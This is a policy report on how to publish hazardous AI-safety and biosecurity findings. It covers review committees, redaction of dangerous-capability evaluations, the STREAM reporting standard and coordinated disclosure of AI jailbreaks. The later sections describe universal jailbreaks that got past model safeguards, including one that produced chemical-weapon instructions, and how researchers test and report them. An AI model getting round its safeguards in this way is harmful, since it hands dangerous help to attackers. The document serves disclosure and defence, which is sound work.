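Wasil and colleagues propose that researchers fill out a questionnaire before any major release. It covers possible misuse, effects on competition between AI companies, alternatives to full disclosure and the benefits of sharing. They cite evidence that checklists in health care improve communication and reduce fatal complications. They also warn that researchers may fill out the form as a formality, or use it to justify a decision they have already made.

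Navaie's committee would complete and sign a template with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access could reduce the risk
4. which disclosure level applies
5. a date or condition for looking again at the restriction

A missing part is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. The disclosure levels are public release, public release with redactions, controlled access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Even when they delay release, the authors state publicly that they are withholding something and why.

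A public log would then list the disclosure level, the types of material withheld, the next review date and the names of the committee members who signed. Navaie wants names included so that individuals are accountable for each decision and challengers know whom to address.

Conjecture takes nearly the opposite approach to records. It keeps a list of who knows each secret and what they may say about it, but prefers employees to share secrets verbally rather than in writing. Ideally, people who don't need to know would not even learn how many secret projects there are. The company reasons that outsiders may look harder at a technique if they learn that Conjecture is interested in it. For a few findings, this is a serious objection to a public log. Recording that a group has withheld "elicitation tools" reveals little, but recording that it has withheld a new way to train models cheaply might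 prompt others to search for it. The committee could make such entries vaguer and give an outside reviewer the full reasons. Without any written reasons, it is very hard for anyone, including the company itself, to check the decision later.

METR logs slips and near misses in handling confidential information, and its staff review them. Some leaks are easy to overlook. For example, if an evaluator confirms that it does not have access to a certain model, a listener may work out which models it does have. A publication committee could keep a similar log of restrictions that turned out to be unnecessary and releases it later regretted.

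The policies also differ in how much of them is public. Conjecture published its rules almost word for word, leaving out the details of its information security. METR published a summary with excerpts, and MIRI explained its reasons at length without setting out a procedure. The version on Conjecture's website is dated July 2022, so it is weak evidence of what the company does now.

Navaie bases his case for a written record partly on a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an outside check of its central claim, and only one met his marker for transparency, although nine discussed their limitations in some substance. The sample is small, and Navaie, who is also proposing the remedy, coded it alone. He is working on a larger study with at least 30 papers and a second coder.

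The pilot provides no evidence on whether the committees would work. To test this, Navaie proposes that a conference, funder or laboratory apply his rules to one group of projects and compare the results with a control group. Until someone runs such a trial, he considers the code a well-specified proposal and not a validated intervention.

### When they look again

A restriction may become pointless within months because another group has published the method or the developer has fixed the flaw. Soares accepted in 2018 that delaying the release of MIRI's results would leave others less time to build on them and make duplicated work more likely, but he set no date for reconsidering what MIRI withheld. Conjecture planned to discuss its policy every quarter and to update the lists of people who know each secret. It did not require anyone at those meetings to ask whether a project still needed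 to be secret.

Wasil and colleagues propose a mechanism that would automatically reopen decisions to withhold a result. Researchers would write up the sensitive result and store it in an encrypted, time-stamped repository with a short explanation of why they are withholding it. They would publish it when another team published something sufficiently similar, and could also publish it after a set period. The time stamp would protect some of their credit, as Robert Hooke protected his claim to the law of springs by first publishing it as an anagram. Wasil and colleagues concede that the two teams would probably still have to share the citations, and that someone would have to judge what counts as sufficiently similar.

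This rule was designed mostly for insights that help companies build stronger models, and it needs more care when applied to a method of attack. If another team has published only an outline of the method, releasing a complete version could still add a lot of harm. The other team's paper is a good reason to hold a new review, but it shouldn't trigger publication by itself.

### An invented case

Suppose a nonprofit tests whether a model with downloadable weights helps novices attack computer networks. On practice networks, novices complete 15% of the exercises without the model and 40% with it, but they reach 40% only when they use a toolkit that the researchers spent six weeks building. The researchers want to publish the success rates, the toolkit and the transcripts. A colleague objects to releasing the toolkit, and the nonprofit convenes a committee under Navaie's rules. Its members are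 the lead author, a safety researcher from another institute and an outside specialist in network security.

| Part of the template | The committee's entry |
|---|---|
| Who could misuse it, how and on what scale | Criminals with some technical skill could use the toolkit against many small organisations. State hackers probably have better tools already. |
| Plausibility and harm | Some misuse is likely within a year. Most victims would lose a few days' work, but an attack on a hospital could be much worse. Success rates on real networks may be lower. |
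| Ways to reduce the risk | The paper can report the success rates without the toolkit or transcripts. Vetted researchers can use both to replicate the result. Nobody can recall the model, because people have already downloaded it. |
| Disclosure level | Paper: public with redactions. Toolkit and transcripts: controlled access. |
| When to look again | In six months, or sooner if someone else publishes a comparable toolkit. |

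The public log would show that the nonprofit is withholding elicitation tools and transcripts, at which levels, until when and on whose authority. A firm that tests hospital networks might appeal, arguing that it needs the tools to protect its clients. A new committee could keep the restriction and add the firm to the list of vetted users.

The appeal also shows that the template, like RAND's matrix, has no line for the benefits of publication (D in the value formula). Navaie presumably takes those benefits for granted, since he treats openness as the default. The committee should still add a line on who would use the withheld material for defence and what they would lose without it.

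The same case could easily go wrong. Suppose the lead author emails the full draft, including the toolkit, to 20 colleagues for comments before anyone thinks of a review. The committee can still change the public version, but it no longer controls who has the toolkit. The team may also have promised the paper to a conference by then and have little patience for changes. The nonprofit should have held a short review when the team proposed to build the toolkit and another when it had its first results, before any draft left the group.

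Suppose the committee consists of the nonprofit's director and the lead author's supervisor. The director may want a striking result to show funders, or may worry about offending the company that made the model. Either motive can determine the outcome without appearing in the template. Junior authors are unlikely to argue with the people who decide whether to renew their contracts. An outside member who signs the record has less to lose by disagreeing, and the nonprofit can make disagreement easier by letting any member attach a written dissent. Managers can still make the final decision, as long as they have to explain in writing why they overruled the committee.

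The last entry in the template can also fail if the committee writes "until the risk has fallen" and gives nobody the job of checking. The restriction may then last for years. Even after the lead author has changed jobs and better tools online have made the toolkit obsolete, other researchers still cannot use it to check the 40% figure. A condition such as the publication of a comparable toolkit helps only if someone is watching for it. The committee should also set a fixed review date, name the person who will call the meeting, and let the restriction lapse if nobody renews it. Automatic release would be reckless for the few findings that would remain dangerous for decades, so if the review date for one of these is missed, a new committee should decide instead.

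## Reporting a dangerous-capability result without its method

When a review committee decides to publish a dangerous-capability result with redactions, the usual candidates for removal are the test questions, the elicitation details, the model's answers, and the names of particular pathogens, chemicals or targets. If the authors cut too little, they may publish a guide to causing harm, but cutting too much forces readers to take the result on trust.

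### What readers need

Much of what readers need to judge a result is of no use to an attacker. In the invented case of the network-attack toolkit, novices' success rate was 15% without the model and 40% with it. If each novice tried one exercise and there were 20 novices in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point difference runs from about −2 to 52 points, so the model may have made no difference. With 200 in each group, it runs from about 17 to 33 points. Readers therefore need to know the group size, and publishing it is harmless.

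Readers need a baseline, since a score of 60% means little until they know whether experts score 40% or 90%. The report should set out its threat model, meaning who might cause harm, by what route, and how the AI system would help them. It should explain how the testers scored the answers, which version of the model they tested, and whether its safeguards were on. It should state what the authors withheld and why.

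Authors can usually replace what they cut with something useful. One test question with the sensitive words blacked out gives an idea of the test's difficulty. A list of general techniques and hours worked shows how hard the testers tried, without revealing their prompts. Authors can also report scores instead of the model's answers, and a category such as "a restricted virus" instead of a name. These substitutes leave out details that experts use to evaluate the test. For example, a virologist who doesn't know which virus the testers chose will find it harder to judge whether the task was realistic.

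Test material may be withheld for reasons other than hazard. Published questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores. A company may also regard its elicitation methods as commercially valuable. Authors should specify which reason applies, because some justify less secrecy than others. For example, publishing one question from a test of several hundred would barely affect later scores, so fear of contamination is a poor reason to publish none.

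Biologists have faced this problem for decades. In 2003, a group of 32 journal editors asked their peers to remove dangerous information from papers but leave enough detail for independent verification, according to Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research*. These two aims conflict whenever the method is the dangerous information.

### The STREAM standard

AI companies usually publish their dangerous-capability results in the model report, or system card, that accompanies a new model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what these reports should contain, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version has 28 criteria in six categories and covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

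| Category | Criteria | What the report should give | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and a sample question with an answer | Sensitive parts of the sample |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of questions, the origin of the answer key, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed | Graders' identities and parts of their instructions |
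| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, and the techniques used to bring out its abilities | Sensitive techniques, if an outside party has seen them |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | No specific allowance |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores and how the testers obtained them, or a reason for having none and another point of comparison | No specific allowance |
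| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time available for review, and any disagreements | Sensitive details of disagreements |

At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. A test graded by people, for example, doesn't need a description of an automated grader. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. On uncertainty, a report earns half a point for giving a measure such as a confidence interval, and a whole point if it also gives the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion.

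Several criteria concern the company's judgement, so meeting them reveals nothing about the method. Developers should disclose what results would have led them to rate the model as more dangerous, and whether they recorded this before testing. Otherwise a company can move the threshold after seeing the score. They should also disclose how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether its members disagreed.

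STREAM has a procedure for details that are too sensitive to include even in redacted form. The developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and names that body in the report. The body then provides an attestation, which is a statement about what it saw, and the developer loses no credit for the omission. Readers don't learn the elicitation method, but they learn that an outsider examined it and what the outsider concluded. STREAM recommends this procedure for any hazardous detail, including those it does not anticipate.

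An attestation's reliability is limited by the outsider's access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator might confirm that the developer used the techniques it described, but could hardly rule out that better ones would have worked. Attestations should therefore include how long the outsider had and what material it saw.

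STREAM grades only the reporting. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it fully, so a high score is no evidence that the model is safe.

### Three company reports from 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the companies had published before the standard existed. The graders had helped write the standard, which is a reason for some caution, although they invited the companies' safety teams to object.

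The companies at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and fully met eight, when each criterion was judged by its best example. Their reporting of individual tests was much worse. The Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any test. None of the reports gave a sample question, full elicitation details or the evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion.

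Some of the gaps were unrelated to hazard. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. The test's designers later recommended a harder version that requires a model to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used but did not warn about its effect, so a reader could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

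Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Publishing an answer format or an expert's average score would not help anyone build a weapon.

Other omissions are harder to interpret. Anthropic described a private 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the test required the model to recall facts or to plan. A developer might withhold elicitation details out of concern about attackers or about competitors. Reed and colleagues recommend an attestation in either case.

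Their sample covers three reports from a few months of 2025, and it seemed to them that reporting had become more detailed over time, so the results are a poor guide to what companies publish now.

### A trial that used harmless materials

Another approach is to design a study whose method is safe to publish. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills relevant to making a virus. They used a harmless virus and arranged the tasks so that together they would not produce anything dangerous, which allowed them to describe the tasks and pass marks in some detail.

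The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

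Reporting only "no significant difference" would have been accurate but badly misleading, because the result is weak evidence that the models did not help. The paper gives readers enough detail to see this. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

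STREAM's first version does not cover such trials, but McCaslin and colleagues include preliminary advice on them, and the trial's paper reports most of what they recommend. It describes how the researchers recruited participants, as well as the participants' experience and AI training. This overlap is perhaps unsurprising, since Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial and the corresponding author of STREAM.

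Outsiders can check much more. The researchers registered the study before it started, registered the analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, and published their analysis code. They also disclosed that, after the trial ended but before they knew the group assignments, they lowered the pass mark for producing the virus. A sceptic can compare the plan with the paper and ask whether the change mattered.

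Less is available about what the participants asked the models. The paper summarises their conversations, including the models' frequent errors on the DNA task, but its statements on data and code don't mention the transcripts. There could be good reasons to withhold them, since the models had no filters and the participants have a claim to privacy. Without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell how often the models gave sound advice that a beginner failed to follow.

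An advisory board assessed the risks of publishing and authorised the paper. Two funders were represented on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models. The researchers state that funders had no authority over the trial's design, but they don't report whether the board asked for anything to be removed. They could have reported this in one sentence, similar to an evaluator's redaction summary statement.

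Harmless materials also make a test less realistic. Someone trying to make a dangerous virus would have to obtain supplies, set up a laboratory and combine the steps into one project. The participants did not have to do any of this, so the trial measured help with separate skills and not with a whole attack.

The type of task also matters. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported eight days later that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based biology tasks. Both studies can be right, because answering a question on a screen requires none of the manual skill of laboratory work. Redacting the type of task would hide the most likely explanation for the difference in results.

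### The H5N1 influenza papers

Redaction is harder when the experiment itself is dangerous. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each found that altered H5N1 bird-flu viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier's group submitted its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's group submitted its paper to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person.

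The US government had funded the research and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside advisers, to review the papers. In December 2011, the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not compel them. The journals took the recommendation seriously but wanted the government to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. Countries with outbreaks, for instance, would want to know which genetic changes to look for.

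The government never found a workable way to share the details only with qualified people. Freedom-of-information law might have forced it to release any details it held, and export controls complicated sending them abroad. Someone would also have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that no one could set up such a system quickly, and they preferred full publication after a delay.

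The board met again in March to consider revised papers, and voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier had by then clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable someone to endanger the public, and that the details could help countries watch for dangerous strains. The lack of a system for sharing redacted details with defenders also counted against redaction. One member, Michael Osterholm, later complained that officials had designed the meeting's agenda to produce this outcome. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

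In the value formula, the board had lowered its estimate of the harm from attackers (A) and learned that redaction would hurt defenders more (D) than it had assumed. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that redacting the papers was wrong in principle, but much better evidence that reviewers should find out who will hold the missing details, and who may see them, before recommending redaction.

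### A drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company, uses AI to search for new medicines, and its software normally avoids toxic molecules. For a Swiss conference on new technology and weapons, its scientists set the software to look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The company made none of these molecules, which included known nerve agents and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

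Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They published the idea, the running time and the number of molecules, but not the list of molecules or a working version of the system. They wanted to warn other companies, most of which had probably never considered that their software could do this. They also suggested that developers offer such models through online services, so that they can control how the models are used.

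The warning needed very little technical detail, so most readers lost nothing by not seeing the list of molecules. But the idea was most of the method, so a one-sentence description was enough for anyone with similar software and some skill to understand what the company had done. Urbina and colleagues acknowledged that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

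The figure of 40,000 is also less informative than it looks because the software only predicted toxicity. Nobody tested whether the new molecules were toxic or whether a chemist could make them. Readers could not estimate how many were false alarms, and they had no comparison with what a chemist could find in existing databases. The company could have asked an outside toxicologist to examine a sample under a confidentiality agreement and published the estimated error rate. That would have made the warning more credible without revealing any of the molecules.

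### Microsoft's paper on DNA screening

Starting in 2023, the Microsoft team whose reviewers James Diggans discussed at the National Academies workshop used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins into more than 70,000 variants, entirely on computers. Many of the variants got past some of the software that screens DNA orders, a flaw that others could fix.

The team treated the finding much as security researchers treat a software flaw. It told government bodies and the makers of the screening software about it in confidence, and they spent about ten months developing and testing fixes. The public account, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in October. By then the improved software caught about 97% of the variants that the team thought most likely to work.

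The team also arranged a way for vetted researchers to get the sensitive data and code, which the government had failed to do for the H5N1 papers. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, holds the material and checks who applicants are and why they want it. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, so an applicant may receive only some of it. Microsoft funded the arrangement for the long term, and the plan allows material to be released once it is no longer sensitive. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of its usual requirement to make data available.

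This is the best of the three cases to copy, but it had advantages that many findings lack. A fix existed, only a few organisations had to install it, and a large company could pay for years of work and storage. The fix is also incomplete, since about 3% of the variants predicted most likely to work still got through, and some DNA suppliers may not screen orders at all. The team did not make the proteins, so the 97% detection rate depends on computer predictions about which variants would work.

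### How redaction fails

Redacting the method cannot prevent someone from reproducing a finding if the result alone is enough to guide them. The drug-discovery case came close to this. Authors should ask what a skilled person would try after reading the title and abstract. If that is roughly what the authors did themselves, redacting the methods section will do little, and they have to decide whether to publish the result at all.

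Details may have been shared before the review starts. Fouchier described his results at a conference in September 2011, three months before the board made its recommendation. Reviewers therefore need a list of any talks, drafts and grant applications that contain the details.

Details can also survive in parts of a paper that nobody thinks to redact. A reference list can point to the source of a technique, a chart's labels can identify a chemical, and a software acknowledgement can reveal which tool the researchers used. Urbina and colleagues included a chart that grouped generated molecules by similarity and marked a known nerve agent. It is very unlikely that anyone could recover a molecule from that chart, but a more detailed one might have been less safe. Even STREAM's model example of a redacted answer keeps the number of steps and their approximate length, which helps readers judge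 how hard the task was but also gives a rough outline to anyone trying to reconstruct the answer.

Readers may also work out the missing details themselves, and language models now give non-specialists some of a specialist's ability to do so. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The laboratory trial suggests that such models helped beginners much less in practice, but it used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at supplying a missing step.

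Before publishing, authors can test whether readers could work out the method from the redacted draft. They can give the draft to a trusted specialist who has not worked on the project, along with a capable model on a secure system, and ask the specialist to reconstruct what is missing. If the specialist succeeds in an afternoon, the redaction protects very little. A failure is less informative, because an attacker may have more time. The authors should keep any reconstruction as secure as the original method.

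### The replication objection

Redaction also makes replication harder, so an error in an alarming result may go unnoticed while governments write rules and companies restrict useful tools in response. Authors and funders may benefit from the attention an alarming result attracts, so good intentions are not a sufficient safeguard.

Research on AI and biological weapons shows how much a better test can change an assessment of risk. *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (Soice and colleagues, 2023) described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training needed no more than an hour to get chatbots to provide information relevant to causing a pandemic. No group worked without chatbots, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND included an internet-only group in their study and reported in 2024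 that language models made no statistically significant difference to the viability of the attack plans. That result applied to the models of the time, but it gave policymakers a comparison that the classroom exercise could not.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for such checks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records about the laboratory trial. According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters predicted success rates on the core tasks of 27% with models and 12% without, but the actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. Without the trial, policy might have been based on the forecasts.

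The usual response is to give vetted replicators controlled access to the method. This is more demanding than an attestation because replicators repeat some or all of the work. They need the test questions, the elicitation tools and the same version of the model, even if the developer has since replaced it. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can protect sensitive material with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, file-access logs and supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries already use.

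Vetting reduces the number of people who can find a mistake, and it gives whoever selects the replicators some influence over the verdict. A developer that wants a reassuring result may choose replicators who depend on it for future work, and researchers with a striking result may choose friends. An independent custodian like IBBIS is better placed to choose them, provided it admits qualified critics and gives written reasons when it refuses someone. Vetted replication also takes time, so policymakers may have to act on a redacted result before anyone has checked it. If so, they should prefer measures they can reverse.

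Replicators should be allowed to publish their findings whether or not they match the original result, and they rarely need to reveal the method to do it. Suppose a second team gives the withheld toolkit to a new group of novices, and their success rate rises from 15% to 22% instead of to the 40% originally reported. The team can publish those figures, the group sizes and the confidence interval without releasing the toolkit.

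## Notifying the developer whose model is affected

To repair its model, the affected developer usually needs the method that researchers cut from the public report. But someone who finds a flaw in an AI model may not know whom to tell, and may have to agree to permanent secrecy to report it.

Most of the disagreement is about jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so it is usually more dangerous than one that works on a single question.

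### From a finding to a report

Before notifying the company, a researcher who finds a jailbreak in its chatbot has to check that the result was not a fluke, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, compare this to testing a spam filter. Everyone expects a filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but an easy way to get any message past the filter is worth reporting. The researcher might repeat her attempt 20 times and record every success and failure. She should also note the date and the model version, because the company may change the model the next day.

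The researcher should test with the least dangerous request that the safeguards ought to block, and stop once she has shown that they fail. Full instructions for a weapon would add little to her report, and she would then have to keep them secure. If the developer wants to judge how accurate the answers are, it can generate them itself using her method.

A researcher should not try to reproduce a flaw that yields sexual images of children, because possessing them can be a crime even if they are evidence. She should instead contact the authorities that handle such material. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that few gave any guidance on such cases.

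Next, she needs to find the right channel. Many companies name a contact for security reports in a file called security.txt on their website. Anthropic's file links to a reporting form and gives an expiry date. Old links can be out of date, since Anthropic has closed one reporting programme and now sends people to another. She should also check what each channel accepts. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers flaws in the company's computer systems, while jailbreaks go to separate programmes. If no channel fits, her first message can describe the problem and its likely severity, leave out the method, and ask for a secure way to send the rest.

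A researcher should read the developer's disclosure terms before she sends the method, since she will have little bargaining power afterwards. She needs to know when she may publish, whether she may warn other developers and governments, and whether the developer promises not to sue her.

A useful report contains roughly the following.

| What to include | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Model, version and mode, how the researcher reached it, and her location | The same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product, and local law may matter |
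| The steps, with a few sample requests and answers | Staff have to reproduce the flaw before they can fix it |
| Number of attempts and successes | This separates a flaw from an occasional error and gives a baseline for testing the fix |
| Who could misuse the flaw, and how | This helps staff decide what to fix first |
| Other models that are or may be affected | Other developers may need a warning |
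| Whether anyone has already published the flaw | A public flaw is more urgent |
| A proposed publication date | Both sides can then agree on an embargo |

Longpre and colleagues found that most of the 12 reporting systems they examined asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. The only two that asked whether the flaw was already public were Google's and the one run by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. A vague report may also earn the researcher nothing, because Anthropic's public bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, offers no reward if staff cannot reproduce the issue.

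A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on other companies' models. Trying it on all of them would produce more harmful output and might break several companies' rules, so the researcher can warn developers of similar models without testing each one. If the chatbot runs on a model that another company made, she should tell both companies, because the one that built the chatbot may be unable to change the model.

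She should keep a log of when she sent the report, when someone acknowledged it, what the company promised and when it said it had fixed the flaw. The log will matter if the company ignores her. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) gives an example. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who now manages research at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, emailed xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and has contacts inside them. Even so, he finds that companies dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own schedule for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

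After a reasonable wait, the researcher can write to a named person on the company's safety team, then to CERT/CC or a government body that handles AI security. If nobody acts by the agreed or proposed date (90 days is a common period in software security), she can disclose that the flaw exists and how serious it is, without revealing the method. This warns users and puts pressure on the company, but it also alerts attackers to the flaw.

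### Which reports companies accept

Many AI companies have no public channel for reporting a finding. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched security.txt files, bug-bounty platforms and the web for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, taken from product lists by the market-research firm Gartner. They found no public reporting channel, not even an email address, for 96 vendors (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that make models did better than companies that build products on them. About half of the model makers mentioned AI risks, and 8% had no channel.

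Piao and colleagues then read the 48 policies closely and counted which flaws the vendors accepted or excluded.

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
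| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. For example, the 27% acceptance rate that Piao and colleagues report for jailbreaks is 3 mentions out of 11. Vendors nearly always accept reports of flaws that expose customers' data or the company's own property, but they often exclude flaws that let a user obtain harmful content. Most evidence that a model will assist with weapons work falls into the second group.

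Piao and colleagues also classified all 264 vendors as proactive, silent or restrictive. The 46 proactive vendors address AI flaws in their policies or offer another way to report them. The 115 silent vendors have policies that don't mention AI, although some accept reports of AI flaws anyway. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed an AI flaw that its policy doesn't cover. The remaining 103 vendors were restrictive.

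The labels can be misleading. Of the 103 vendors labelled restrictive, 96 had no channel and only seven explicitly refused AI reports. Many of the 96 may be young companies that have not yet set up a security process. A company labelled proactive may still refuse the reports that matter most here. Piao and colleagues put Google and Meta among the nine most supportive vendors, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, both exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

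Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the largest developers' arrangements in August 2026 and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report a jailbreak. The table combines their account with the terms Anthropic published in March 2026 and the reasons Piao and colleagues collected from OpenAI and Meta in 2025.

| Company | How an outsider can report a jailbreak | Conditions or reasons |
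|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological | Apply to join a closed bug bounty | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and can earn up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber | Submit to an open programme for its model Claude Fable 5 | No non-disclosure agreement and no payment |
| OpenAI | Apply to join a closed bug bounty on weapons-related answers | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI keeps other model flaws out of its main bounty because it cannot fix them directly one by one |
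| Google | Use the feedback button or legal-complaint form in its products | Google considers jailbreaks a long-term problem that needs work across several disciplines |
| Meta | Its disclosure programme excludes them | Meta excludes some AI flaws because people cannot reproduce them consistently |
| SpaceXAI | Email its safety address | Its bug bounty excludes problems with the model |

Google's product forms are a poor substitute for a reporting channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found no place to describe a method rather than a particular answer, and no sign that anyone would act on the report.

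### Why AI flaws do not fit software disclosure

The companies' reasons for excluding jailbreaks are partly persuasive. A model has no single line of code to patch, and other wordings may still work after the developer retrains it or adds a filter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, so blocking one would have left many others.

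Google told Piao and colleagues' readers, in effect, that full mitigation may be impossible, and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

Full mitigation may well be impossible, but developers can still block a reported method and its close variants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some techniques let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The point about sessions is weaker because, although it makes sense for flaws that threaten other users' accounts, a person who extracts weapons advice in a private session can harm people who have never used the product.

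Fixes are also hard to confirm. If the researcher's jailbreak worked in 18 of 20 attempts before the repair and in none of 20 afterwards, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), and an attacker can keep trying. Cattell and colleagues add that outsiders often cannot see which version of a model they are using, and that a later version may bring back an old flaw. They suggest that developers keep the samples from each accepted report and rerun them regularly.

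Severity is another source of dispute. Software security has a common scoring system, but AI developers and governments have no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Researchers at Amazon and other companies reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that led the US government to restrict the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak potentially narrow, and the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote in late June that its exact severity was still contested.

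Jailbreaks also transfer between models, so many companies may need to know about the same one. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors. If the first company to learn of a jailbreak fixes its own model and tells no one, attackers can still use the same method on other companies' models.

Open-weight models are the hardest case because the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. The developer can still warn the companies that host the model, and a private report gives them time to add filters, but delaying publication after that protects few people.

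### Secrecy terms

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to the non-disclosure agreements that researchers must sign to join a closed programme. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw traditionally keeps quiet for a few months and then publishes, but the AI agreements have no end date. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic may use or publish their submissions indefinitely.

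It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. A researcher who wants to do so should get written permission before submitting the method. Someone who refuses to sign the agreement, or whose application fails, has no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak to the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many people in this position post their jailbreaks on social media, which the agreements are supposed to prevent.

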